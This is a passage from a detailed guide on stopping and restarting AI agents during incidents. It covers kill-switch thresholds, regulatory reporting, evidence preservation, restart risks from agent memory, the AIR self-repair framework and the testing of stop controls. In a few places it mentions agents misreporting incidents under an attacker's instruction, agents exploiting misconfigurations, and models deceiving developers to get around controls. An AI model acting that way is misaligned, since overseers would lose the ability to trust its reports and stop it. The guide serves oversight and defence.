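If every alarm had a 5% chance of being a real incident, 19 out of 20 stops would be needless, but stopping for the one real incident would justify them all. Few managers would tolerate an engineer who was wrong that often, which is a good reason to agree in advance on the probability that justifies a stop and write it down.

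A cheaper stop is justified at a lower probability of damage. If disabling one tool costs $5,000 and would avert the same $1 million of damage, it is worth doing when the probability of that damage is above 0.5%. This is another reason to have narrow controls as well as a full shutdown.

### Where the threshold rule fails

The rule requires a probability, which is often unknown. Suppose real incidents occur in one hour out of every 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary hours, an alarm means about an 8% chance of a real incident, and the company should stop the system. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, the chance falls to about 4%, and the company should keep the system running. A company can estimate a false-alarm rate from its logs, but it has no such record for a kind of failure it has never seen. For such failures, it is safer to use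 the highest plausible probability, or to begin with a stop that causes little disruption.

The rule also considers only stopping now or not stopping at all, but the engineer could check first. Suppose that each minute of delay costs $50,000 if the incident is real, and that a one-minute check would show whether it is. With the figures above, checking first is better than stopping immediately as long as the probability of a real incident is below 50%. But checks are rarely that quick and conclusive. Knight's staff spent most of 45 minutes looking for the cause. A company that allows checking should therefore set a deadline, after which the engineer stops the system whether or not anyone has found the fault.

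Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. The calculation relies on averages, which are useful only if the organisation survives to face the next incident. It can absorb many needless stops at $50,000 each, but one loss on Knight's scale might put it out of business. If the harm is somebody's death, there may be no defensible figure for *H*. For such cases, a company can specify in advance which signs require an immediate stop, regardless of the outage cost.

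Finally, the harm may fall on other people while the operator pays for the outage. Suppose only $100,000 of the $950,000 would fall on the operator. Its own threshold is then 50,000 / 150,000, or 33%. Between 5% and 33%, the operator does better by carrying on, although stopping would be better for everyone combined. The Knight incident also affected outsiders, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% and some traders got worse prices.

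Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist, thinks a working kill switch may go unused because a shutdown disrupts operations and hurts a company's competitive position. "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," he told Hall, even when one is trivial to build. The threshold arithmetic supports his point. But bad incentives don't fully explain slow stops, since Knight was losing $10 million of its own money a minute and still did not disconnect, and its staff also lacked instructions.

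Companies can reduce the incentive problem by counting harm to outsiders when they set the threshold, and by promising not to punish anyone for a needless stop made in good faith. They can also make stopping the default. Nitzberg suggests that data-centre chips could run only while they receive a keep-alive message every minute. A deployer could apply the same idea to its agents by requiring a named person to renew the agents' permission to run at the start of each shift. Each decision to continue could then be traced to someone, though people could easily start renewing permission without thinking.

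None of these measures binds a company that would rather keep its system running, so some requirements to stop have to come from outside the company. For example, the AI Act will require deployers to suspend a dangerous high-risk system regardless of what the outage costs them.

### The Reserve Bank of India's guidance

India's central bank, the RBI, has asked for shutdown controls on AI in finance. Its draft guidance, released on June 24, covers all the models a regulated institution uses, including AI and models from outside suppliers (RBI, 2026). It applies to 11 kinds of institution, including banks, other lenders and credit information companies.

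The draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* says institutions should establish robust human oversight of AI models, including those that make decisions automatically. The safeguards it lists include "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements". Overseers should have enough expertise to challenge or override a model's output, or to escalate concerns. Oversight should also account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and institutions should periodically review overrides, incidents and near misses.

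Two further provisions affect the decision to stop. An institution should act in good time if a model's risk exceeds what it has agreed to accept, for example by restricting or retiring the model, and report to the board's risk committee. Its continuity plans should include fallbacks, such as manual work or a backup, in case a model fails, degrades or becomes unavailable. A bank with a working fallback has a lower *C*, so it can justify stopping on weaker evidence.

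The RBI issued the guidance on December 3, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), people should still be able to intervene in AI systems and to override, suspend or deactivate them. The draft worded its principles as recommendations, using "should" throughout, but a bank has good reason to take its supervisor's recommendations seriously.

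The draft did not specify which role should have the authority to stop a system, how quickly a stop should take effect or who should approve a restart, so each bank would have to decide these points itself. The RBI has said that further requirements for AI may follow but has not given a date.

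## Running the response from first alert to restart

A company that wants to avoid Knight Capital's delay needs a written response procedure, and NIST's guidance on cybersecurity incidents is a sensible base for one. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. It leaves out detailed instructions because they now change too often and vary too much between organisations, so a company has to write its own.

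The guidance also needs adapting for AI. It covers events that threaten information or computer systems without lawful authority, or that break the law or security policies. An agent that misreads a slow payment and pays twice may fit neither description. The shop should add AI faults to its criteria for declaring an incident, or its on-call security team may reasonably say the problem is someone else's.

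| Step | NIST function | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alert | Detect and Respond | Someone has checked a record that the agent did not write |
| Choose the narrowest stop that will hold | Respond | The duty engineer has named the stop and a time to review it |
| Contain | Respond | The tools receive no new harmful requests |
| Preserve evidence | Respond | Copies sit where the agent can't change them |
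| Remove the cause | Respond | Tests that used to trigger the fault no longer do |
| Restore service in stages | Recover | The agent handles its full workload without the fault |
| Notify | Respond and Recover | Customers, suppliers and authorities have what the shop owes them |
| Review | Identify | Every lesson has an owner and a date |

The steps overlap in practice. Notification begins while staff are still containing the incident, and they have to preserve some evidence before they finish stopping the system.

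### Confirming the alert and choosing a stop

Nelson and colleagues recommend a quick first review to establish whether an incident has occurred, followed by an estimate of its severity and urgency. If the system is an agent, reviewers have to check more than its own transcript, which may show only one refund when the payment firm has recorded two.

The first report of an incident may come from outside the company. Nelson and colleagues advise companies to take such reports seriously, and give the example of a caller who claims that one of the company's systems is attacking the caller's. A company whose agents have internet access has more reason than most to expect such calls.

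The engineer then picks the narrowest level of stop that blocks every route to the harm. NIST's guidance suggests also considering how long a containment measure should last, since some workarounds must be removed within hours and others can stay for two weeks. Without a review time, a block on refunds may stay in place after the incident ends because nobody remembers who set it.

Outside firms can help contain an incident. The guidance suggests authorising internet and cloud providers to act automatically in certain incidents, and the shop could similarly allow its payment firm to hold refunds above an agreed rate. The contract should state this permission explicitly, because a firm that is unsure of its authority will probably call the shop before acting.

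### Saving evidence before a stop destroys it

An agent acts on text that it has gathered during its run, and some of that text may exist only in the working memory of a live process. The shop needs to save more than its ordinary server logs:

| What to save | What it can show | What can destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| The full text sent to the model at each step | What the model had read when it chose the action | Ending the agent loop |
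| Retrieved documents and web pages | Whether a wrong or malicious passage misled it | An edit by the page's owner |
| Long-term memory, with dates | Whether an earlier session introduced the fault | Later sessions, or a hasty clean-up |
| Queued jobs and child processes | What the agent had set up to happen next | Cancelling them |
| Files and scripts the agent wrote | Whether anything can run without the model | Deleting the agent's workspace |
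| Model version, settings and any custom weights | Which system produced the output | A supplier's update or the shop's own rollback |
| Requests and replies at each tool | What happened outside the model | Routine deletion of old logs |

This creates a conflict between stopping the agent at once and keeping evidence. Suppose copying everything takes 90 seconds and the agent is overpaying by $50,000 an hour. If the shop copies first, it loses another $1,250. If it kills the agent first, it saves that money but may never learn why the agent overpaid.

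The shop can usually stop the harm without losing evidence by blocking payments first, copying the evidence second and ending the agent's processes last. If the harm isn't confined to one tool, staff can cut the machine's network connection instead, which also leaves the processes and their memory intact. They should still kill the agent immediately if it endangers people or is deleting its own traces. Much less evidence is lost in that case if every model call has been sent to separate storage as it happened.

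Investigators may want to leave a system running during an attack so they can watch what the intruder does. Nelson and colleagues describe organisations that do this by redirecting the intruder to a sandbox, an isolated environment. They warn that delaying containment can let the intruder reach other systems, and they advise consulting the legal department first. For an AI agent, the equivalent is MI9's execution isolation, which uses simulated tools.

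Saved prompts may contain customers' addresses, complaints and sometimes passwords, so only authorised staff should have access to them. A malicious instruction in a retrieved document remains dangerous after the stop. If an investigator asks another language model to summarise the transcript, that model can follow the instruction too, so the second model should have no tools.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes of the incident. Stopping the system is not an investigation, but retraining the model to see whether the fault disappears could well be one.

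### Finding a cause that may not reproduce

Investigators usually try to reproduce a fault, but one clean rerun does little to rule it out, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. The same input can lead to a duplicate refund on one run and a correct refund on the next.

If a fault appears with probability *q* on each run, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A fault that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. The shop needs about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. At 6,000 refunds a day, a 1% fault rate means 60 wrong refunds.

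Staff can use the saved text to replay the agent's last steps against a simulated payment tool, removing one possible cause at a time. If the agent pays twice in 30 of 100 replays with a certain document and in none of 300 without it, the document is very likely part of the cause. The replay also has to include the conditions outside the model, because an agent that pays twice only when the payment firm responds slowly will pass a test where every reply is instant.

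Sometimes the cause lies with a supplier, such as the model's provider. The provider can see whether it changed the model and the shop can see what the tools did, so the investigation needs records from both. The shop should send the provider the identifiers and times of the faulty requests and ask it to keep its own records. If the model is at fault, the shop can't repair it, but it can return to an earlier version if the provider still offers one, change models, or add an outside check that blocks the bad action whichever model requests it.

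### Why a restart can bring the fault back

Restarting an agent may reload the cause of a fault, whereas restarting a conventional program often clears a temporary one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that store and reuse what they learn, explains this risk. The stored material can include memories, workflow rules, skills and changes to the model itself, any of which can outlast the event that produced it and influence later decisions.

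Memory is the simplest case. Suppose the shop's agent once saved a note to resend a refund when the payment tool doesn't answer. The note may have been right at the time, when a payment really had failed. When payments are only slow, following it produces duplicate refunds, and a restarted agent will read the note and follow it again. A search for malicious content would miss the note. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid.

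Jobs that came due during the outage can quickly bring a fault back. They may all run within seconds of the restart, including the ones staff meant to prevent. Staff should review the queue before switching it on, and then release jobs slowly.

Fine-tuned adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model, are easier to overlook. If the shop trained one on transcripts that include the faulty refunds, returning to last month's base model will not help while the adapter still loads on top of it. Suspended sessions also cause trouble because they resume with the misleading passage still in the conversation. A gateway that stores answers to common questions can keep sending out a bad answer after staff have corrected the model's instructions.

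Deleting the original note may not be enough either, because the agent may have copied its advice into a summary or a script. Chen and colleagues point out that a repair has to deal with every place where the same influence could become active again, even though an attacker needs only one path that works. Their survey, which draws on a pool of 683 papers, found little evidence on repairing such copies or on how agents behave once they resume learning. A company that claims to have cleaned its agent's memory can therefore cite few established methods.

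Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them. For an agent's memory, the right backup is one made before the faulty note was written, and that note may be weeks older than the first alert. If the memory entries have no dates, starting with an empty memory is safer, although the agent will lose some useful information about its customers.

Service should then return in stages, with someone watching for the original fault. In the first stage, the agent could propose refunds while clerks make the payments. It could then pay 5% of refunds itself. At 6,000 refunds a day, that gives the shop its 300 test cases in one day.

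### Letting an agent handle its own incident

Agents can carry out part of this sequence themselves. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) present a system that has an agent check for an incident after it acts, repair any damage and write a rule to prevent a repeat. They describe it as the first incident response framework for language-model agents.

A developer writes each AIR rule mostly in plain English. The "trigger" names the tool whose use activates the rule, the "check" describes what counts as an incident, and the "remediate" part describes the response. For example, one rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code and checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent must delete the copy and confirm that no others remain exposed. The agent then abandons its original task and writes a guardrail rule, and it will check future plans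 against that rule before acting on them.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on an agent that writes and runs code, an agent that controls a simulated household robot, and an agent that operates a web browser. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5. Many of the 1,210 risky tasks produced no incident, because the agent refused or failed. The totals across all risk categories for those that did are:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Blocked in future runs |
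|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 considered repairable | 535 |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

Xiao and colleagues had no earlier system to compare AIR with, so they used a version without the repair instructions as a baseline. When the agents had to work out their own repairs, the robot agent's success rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%, and both took longer. This is decent evidence for writing repair steps in advance, and it probably holds for human responders too.

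The guardrail rules also seemed to work. On a sample of 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. This took only nine rules, so each must have covered several tasks. But the agent repeated the same tasks in every round, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the rules prevent incidents the agent hasn't encountered before.

Repair after an incident has limits. Xiao and colleagues treated 18 of the code agent's 25 risk categories as irreversible, and these categories produced 445 of its 567 incidents. AIR checks for an incident only after the tool has acted, which for a payment is often after the commit point.

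A more basic weakness is that the agent that caused the incident also judges whether one occurred and carries out the containment. If it misunderstood a payment, it may misunderstand the check in the same way. If an attacker's text is steering the agent, that text could also include an instruction to report that nothing is wrong. The evaluation did not test this kind of attack. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning and suggest that the agent refer cases to a person when its confidence is low. That helps when the agent is uncertain, but a misled agent can be confident and so not refer the case.

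AIR is best suited to small, reversible faults, such as deleting a misplaced copy of a file. An outside control should stop the agent, and a separate program should compare the agent's account with the records of the tools it used. A person should read each new guardrail rule before it takes effect. GPT-5 wrote the original AIR rules, and some required impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file.

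### Keeping the service going without the model

The fallback determines how long the shop can leave its agent off. If ten clerks can each settle 60 refunds a day by hand, they clear 600 of the daily 6,000, and the backlog grows by 5,400 a day. The shop should decide beforehand which customers come first and what to tell the others. If the agent is safe enough to propose refunds, each clerk might approve several hundred a day, though at that speed they may start approving refunds without reading them.

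The provider may also stop the system. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, its customers had an outage they had not caused and could not end. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a mandatory kill switch could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for a shutdown.

The shop can use a second model as a fallback, but it should run its replay tests on that model before an emergency. The second model may follow the same instructions differently, and an adapter made for one model will not normally work on another. The shop should also find out whether both models depend on the same provider or cloud host, because two products from different sellers may run on the same underlying model.

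Switching models is a poor response to some incidents. If a bad note in the agent's memory caused the incident, the replacement model will read the same note and may well repeat the mistake while staff believe the problem is fixed.

The provider of a hosted agent may hold customers' conversations and the agent's memory as well as the model, so customers need regular copies in a format they can use elsewhere. For a service that people's safety depends on, the last fallback should be a manual process that staff practise, because there may be no model available.

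### Whom to notify and by when

The shop first calls people who can limit the damage, such as the payment firm, and the clerks who must take over. It then contacts customers who received a wrong refund. A shop with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may already have a plan for telling them. Nelson and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who tells whom and when.

Several new laws also require reports to government. The AI Act deadlines in this table come from its 2024 text, so a provider should check them against Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act.

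| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
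| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

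The California deadlines are in the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, and New York's are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has followed with the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as saying that incident reporting begins a year later.

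None of these laws would make the shop report its refund agent. The state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also define incidents so narrowly that many near misses will go unreported. In New York, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

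New York's 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so developers should record when someone first had those facts. They can report before they have a full explanation, since both states allow an amended report later and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. The 24-hour disclosure goes to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police.

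The public will learn little from individual reports filed with states. California exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even versions shared with legislators may be redacted to protect trade secrets. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

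Other laws may apply to ordinary businesses. If the shop's agent had sent customers' personal data to strangers, for example, EU data protection law would generally require the shop to tell the regulator within 72 hours.

### One incident from Saturday morning to the review

Suppose the shop's agent pays ten refunds a minute, averaging $80 each. Three weeks ago, it saved the note about resending refunds if the payment tool doesn't respond. On Saturday, the payment firm's system slows down.

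| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sat 10:00 | Replies from the payment firm start to time out, and the agent pays every refund twice |
| 10:01 | An automatic alert reports five duplicate refunds |
| 10:03 | The duty engineer finds the duplicates in the payment firm's own records |
| 10:04 | The engineer disables the refund tool, after 40 duplicates worth $3,200 |
| 10:05 | The payment firm agrees to hold 12 of them that have not yet gone through |
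| 10:06 | Six more duplicates appear, from a queued script that holds its own copy of the payment key |
| 10:07 | The engineer revokes the key, and the script's next request fails |
| 10:08 | The engineer suspends the agent's sessions and pauses the queue, while the deputy calls in the clerks |
| 10:10 | Staff begin copying the prompts, memory, queue, scripts and settings |
| 10:25 | With the copies complete, the engineer ends the agent's processes |
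| 11:00 | The shop sends the model provider the times and identifiers of the faulty requests |
| 12:00 | The payment firm's system returns to normal speed |
| 13:30 | In replays with simulated timeouts, the agent pays twice in 82 of 100 runs with its saved memory, and in none of 300 without the note |
| 14:00 | The provider confirms that it has not changed the model |
| 15:00 | Staff remove the note, a summary that repeats it and the script, and the payment firm starts rejecting repeated refund references |
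| 16:00 | The engineer warns the shop's other teams whose agents keep similar notes |
| Sun 09:00 | The head of operations approves a limited restart, in which the agent proposes refunds and clerks pay them |
| Mon 09:00 | The agent pays 5% of refunds itself |
| Tue 09:00 | The share rises to 25% |
| Wed 09:00 | The agent returns to full service |
| Fri 14:00 | Staff review the incident |

The shop made 46 duplicate payments and recovered 12 before they went through, so it lost $2,720. Disabling the refund tool was a reasonable first choice, but it did not last, and the engineer found out only by continuing to watch the payment firm's records afterward.

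Saturday noon was the most dangerous time to restart the agent, because payments were fast again and it would have worked correctly until the next slowdown. Restoring Friday's backup of its memory would not have helped, because the note was already in it. Monday's 300 refunds would have been weak evidence if none of them timed out, so the replays simulated timeouts.

Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them, as the engineer did on Saturday afternoon, and finishing with a written report on the incident, the response and what the organisation learned. At Friday's review, the main question is how a script got its own copy of the payment key. The shop moves the key into the payment gate, where the agent can use it but can't read it, and the duty engineer adds "revoke the key" to the first page of the procedure.

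## Testing whether the stop works

A test during a quiet period could have revealed the script that held its own copy of the payment key before the shop lost any money. Few professionals report that their organisation runs such tests, and most do not know how long a stop would take.

### What a poll can show about stop times

In February 2026, ISACA, an international association for IT audit, security and governance professionals, polled 681 such professionals in Europe. Of these, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour.

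The answers do not show that most organisations could leave a faulty system running for more than half an hour, as ISACA took them to suggest, because a privacy officer who doesn't know the stop time may work with an engineer who does. In the worldwide results, which ISACA (2026) drew from more than 3,400 respondents, 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour and 7% said longer. About four in five of those who gave a time therefore put it at an hour or less. Those estimates are also open to some doubt, since the poll recorded what people believed and did not require them to test a stop. It also counted people rather than organisations, and several respondents may work for the same company.

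More worryingly, ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents worldwide said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. The true share may be higher, because 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). The poll is decent evidence that stop procedures are poorly known, which alone can slow a response.

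### What a test has to establish

The stop command has to reach every running copy of the system. The stop software can confirm shutdown only for the copies it tracks, so testers should compare its confirmation with a separate list, such as the cloud host's record of running machines. They should also look for replacement servers that started after the command went out.

A stop has to end work already under way as well as new requests. To test this, testers can start some harmless work before triggering the stop, such as a slow tool call, a job due in ten minutes and a child process, each of which leaves a record in a test account if it finishes. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that stopping an agent can also start new work, for example if a program begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Someone has to disable that task before stopping the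 agent, so Lu recommends keeping a record of everything an agent delegates, schedules or launches, stored where the agent can't alter it. Testers also need to wait long enough, because ten minutes without activity proves little if the agent's access tokens last an hour.

Evidence that the stop worked should come from a source other than the agent or the stop control. Lu proposes an independent verifier. To check a network block, for example, it would examine a separately collected trace of a test connection. In the shop example, the payment firm's record of refunds would serve the same purpose.

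The fallback has to take over the work, and a short test can hide its limits. The shop's ten clerks can settle only 600 of the 6,000 daily refunds by hand, but they would seem adequate for the first ten minutes. The person on duty also has to be able to act at night. An engineer who tests their own switch at 11:00 on a Tuesday can confirm that it works, but won't find out if the deputy's login expired in March. A better test is to ring the deputy at 03:00 without warning and have them stop the agent from home.

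Finally, the restart has to be safe. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes a December 2024 outage after which some groups of servers kept having problems because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls for verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes. The shop's test therefore ends only when the agent has worked through its queue again without paying anyone twice.

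### Tabletop exercises, partial tests and full stops

Companies can test a stop by talking it through, by trying it on a small share of traffic, or by stopping everything in production. Each kind of test answers only some of the questions above.

| Question | Tabletop exercise | Small share of traffic | Full stop in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the command reach every copy? | No answer | Only for the copies in the test | Yes, if the list of copies is complete |
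| Does all activity cease? | No answer | Largely | Yes, if someone watches for long enough |
| Can the fallback cope? | Only on paper | No, the load is too small | Yes, for as long as the stop lasts |
| Can the right person act at night? | Shows whether people know who that is | Yes, if the test is unannounced | Yes, if the test is unannounced |
| Is the restart safe? | No answer | Misses problems of scale | Yes, for the conditions on that day |

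In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to a real incident talk through a fictional one. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that finds technology for US intelligence agencies, has a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Such an exercise takes little time and is good at exposing gaps in authority, such as a shop where nobody knows who may ask the payment firm to hold refunds. But it doesn't test whether the technical steps work, because a player who says "I revoke the key" is assumed to succeed, even if the key has a second copy.

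For a partial test, the shop could send 1% of refunds to a separate copy of the agent and then stop that copy. This tests the real switch on real refunds, and a mistake affects at most 60 customers a day.

Testing on a small system can miss faults that appear only on a large one. Before its December 2024 outage, OpenAI tried a new monitoring service on a test cluster and saw no problems. In production, the service overloaded the software that administers each cluster, because the load it created grew with the number of machines. Stored network addresses kept other services working for up to 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the rollout continued. This was a test of a monitoring service, but a stop command that works on ten servers could fail on thousands for the same reason.

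A full stop gives the best evidence of whether the stop works. For the shop it causes little disruption, since a 30-minute stop delays about 125 refunds. A hospital would need clinical staff in place first, and might have to stop one department at a time. Even a full stop can make the company look better prepared than it is if everyone knows the date and has a laptop open, so the tests should progress from announced ones at quiet times to unannounced ones at busy times.

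### How often to test

A stop control sits idle most of the time, so it can break without anyone noticing until the next test or the next emergency. Engineers in the process industries call a test that looks for such hidden failures a proof test. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive a formula for how the interval between tests affects the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the safety function doesn't work when someone needs it. If λ is the rate of hidden failures and *T* is the time between tests, then

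*average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2*

The chance that the control breaks between two tests is about λ*T*. A break is equally likely at any moment in that interval, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose the shop's stop control develops a hidden fault at a rate of 0.02 a month, or about once in 50 months. With yearly tests, the probability of failure is 0.02 × 12 / 2, or 0.12. With monthly tests it is 0.01. The same figures give the share of time the control spends broken, which is about six weeks a year with yearly tests and less than four days with monthly ones. (The formula overstates the risk slightly for long intervals, and an exact calculation gives 0.11 for yearly tests.)

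If the agent keeps running during the repair, the exposure continues after the fault is found. A one-week repair adds about 0.005, which raises the monthly figure by about half. If the shop keeps the agent off until the stop works, the repair adds nothing to the figure.

Partial tests can reduce the probability that a stop mechanism fails, but only to a limit, because some faults show up only in a full test. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a shutdown valve that gets a full test every four years and has a failure probability of 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reduces this to 0.015, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014.

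The same applies to partial tests, which cover only a small share of traffic. Suppose 60% of the shop's hidden faults would appear in a partial test and the other 40% only in a full stop. With monthly partial tests and a yearly full stop, the probability of failure is about 0.054, of which 0.048 comes from faults the partial tests cannot reveal. Running the partial tests daily would barely lower this total, but a full stop every quarter would cut it to about 0.018.

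The formula suits functions that people rarely need. HSE gives a limit of about one demand a year, and advises that real demands should be much less frequent than tests. If the shop has to stop its agent every other month, a yearly test is nearly pointless because an incident will probably reveal a fault before the test does.

The switch is also only one part of the stop path. Lundteigen and Rausand add up the failure probabilities of the sensor, logic and valve in an industrial system, and the shop can do the same for its own stop path. If the alert fails one time in 100, the engineer misses the call one time in 20, and the switch fails one time in 100, the stop fails about 7% of the time. Adding a second engineer on call would reduce that more than a perfect switch, which would only lower it to 6%.

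### Why a second stop path can disappoint

Suppose the shop adds a second path for stopping refunds. The first path blocks payments at the gate, and the second asks the payment firm to disable the key. If the paths fail independently and the shop tests both at the same time, the probability that neither works is about (λ*T*)² / 3. With monthly tests that is 0.00013, which is 75 times lower than with one path alone.

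Now suppose that staff reach both controls through the same login system. When the login system is down, they can use neither. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they often model it by assuming that a fixed share of all failures, β, disables both paths at once. The probability becomes

*((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2*

With a β of 10% and monthly tests, the first term is about 0.0001 and the second is 0.001. The second path makes the stop nine times more reliable instead of 75 times, and the shared login accounts for about 90% of the remaining risk.

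| Arrangement | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One stop path | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Two independent paths | 0.019 | 0.00013 |
| Two paths with a 10% common-cause share | 0.028 | 0.0011 |

Adding a third path behind the same login would only reduce the figure from 0.0011 to 0.0010. Halving the common-cause share to 5% would reduce it to about 0.0006, so the shop would do better to spend its money on a separate way to log in.

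Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for many other companies, had this kind of dependency. It secures its own infrastructure with its own products, so a network-wide outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to end it. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. After two global outages in late 2025, the company built backup authorisation for 18 key services and practised using it, including in a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. The shop can run a smaller drill by switching off its usual login and checking whether anyone can still stop the agent.

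### What 60 clean drills prove

Suppose the shop has held 60 drills and the stop has worked every time. If the stop fails with probability *p*, the chance of 60 successes is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.049. So at 95% confidence, the stop could still fail up to about 5% of the time. When no drill has failed, the rule of three gives nearly the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of drills. A single failure among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

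So the drills cannot confirm the 0.01 that the formula gave for monthly tests. As with the replays, showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, or 25 years of monthly drills. Nightly automated tests could reach 300 within a year, but they would test only the software, not the engineer who has to wake up.

The drills also have to be independent of each other. Stopping 60 servers with one command counts as one drill, because a single expired password would have left all 60 running.

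### Where the formulas mislead

Many valves fail at a roughly constant rate because they stick or corrode at unpredictable times. Software doesn't wear out, but a faulty software stop control may work every time in one situation and fail every time in another, so its average failure rate is a poor guide to whether it will work in a particular situation.

Cloudflare (2025) describes a kill switch that disables misbehaving firewall rules across its network. Staff had used it successfully several times before December 5, 2025, when they followed the standard procedure and applied it to a type of rule they had never used it on. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but older code elsewhere tried to use the rule's result and crashed. The outage affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted 25 minutes.

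The mistake had been in the code for years. Another 60 drills on the usual types of rule would all have succeeded, and by the rule of three, each success would have made the switch look more reliable. For faults like this, a company learns more from one stop in a new situation than from repeating an old one. The shop should stop its agent in the middle of each kind of task it performs, starting on a small share of traffic in case the stop itself does damage. Cloudflare's command reached every server within seconds, and the speed that makes a kill switch useful also caused the fault to spread quickly.

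The formula also doesn't account for frequent changes, because it assumes that each test leaves the control as good as new and that only chance can break it afterwards. Cloudflare deployed changes to one of its systems more than 50 times in seven days. At that pace, a company would release about 200 versions between monthly drills, and any of them could break the stop. A business that rents its model must also account for the provider's changes. Lu recommends that the verifier recheck a control whenever a change might affect how it works. In practice, that means running an automatic stop test with every release and saving the full drill for larger changes, such as giving the agent a new tool.

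The most serious flaw is the assumption that an emergency and a failure of the stop are unrelated. In OpenAI's 2024 outage, engineers identified the cause within minutes and knew they had to remove the new monitoring service, but the service had overloaded the cluster administration software they needed to remove it. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after they found the cause, and the last about three hours after the first. A drill that morning, before the overload, would probably have succeeded.

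OpenAI promised to provide emergency access that would work in any circumstances, run tests with deliberately bad changes, and regularly practice replacing a whole cluster. Tests under bad conditions matter even more for agents, which may create those conditions themselves. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to have both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before deployment.

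The formulas still help compare options, such as testing more often or separating two logins, but they are a poor basis for assuring a regulator that a stop fails only once in 900 attempts.

### What to record

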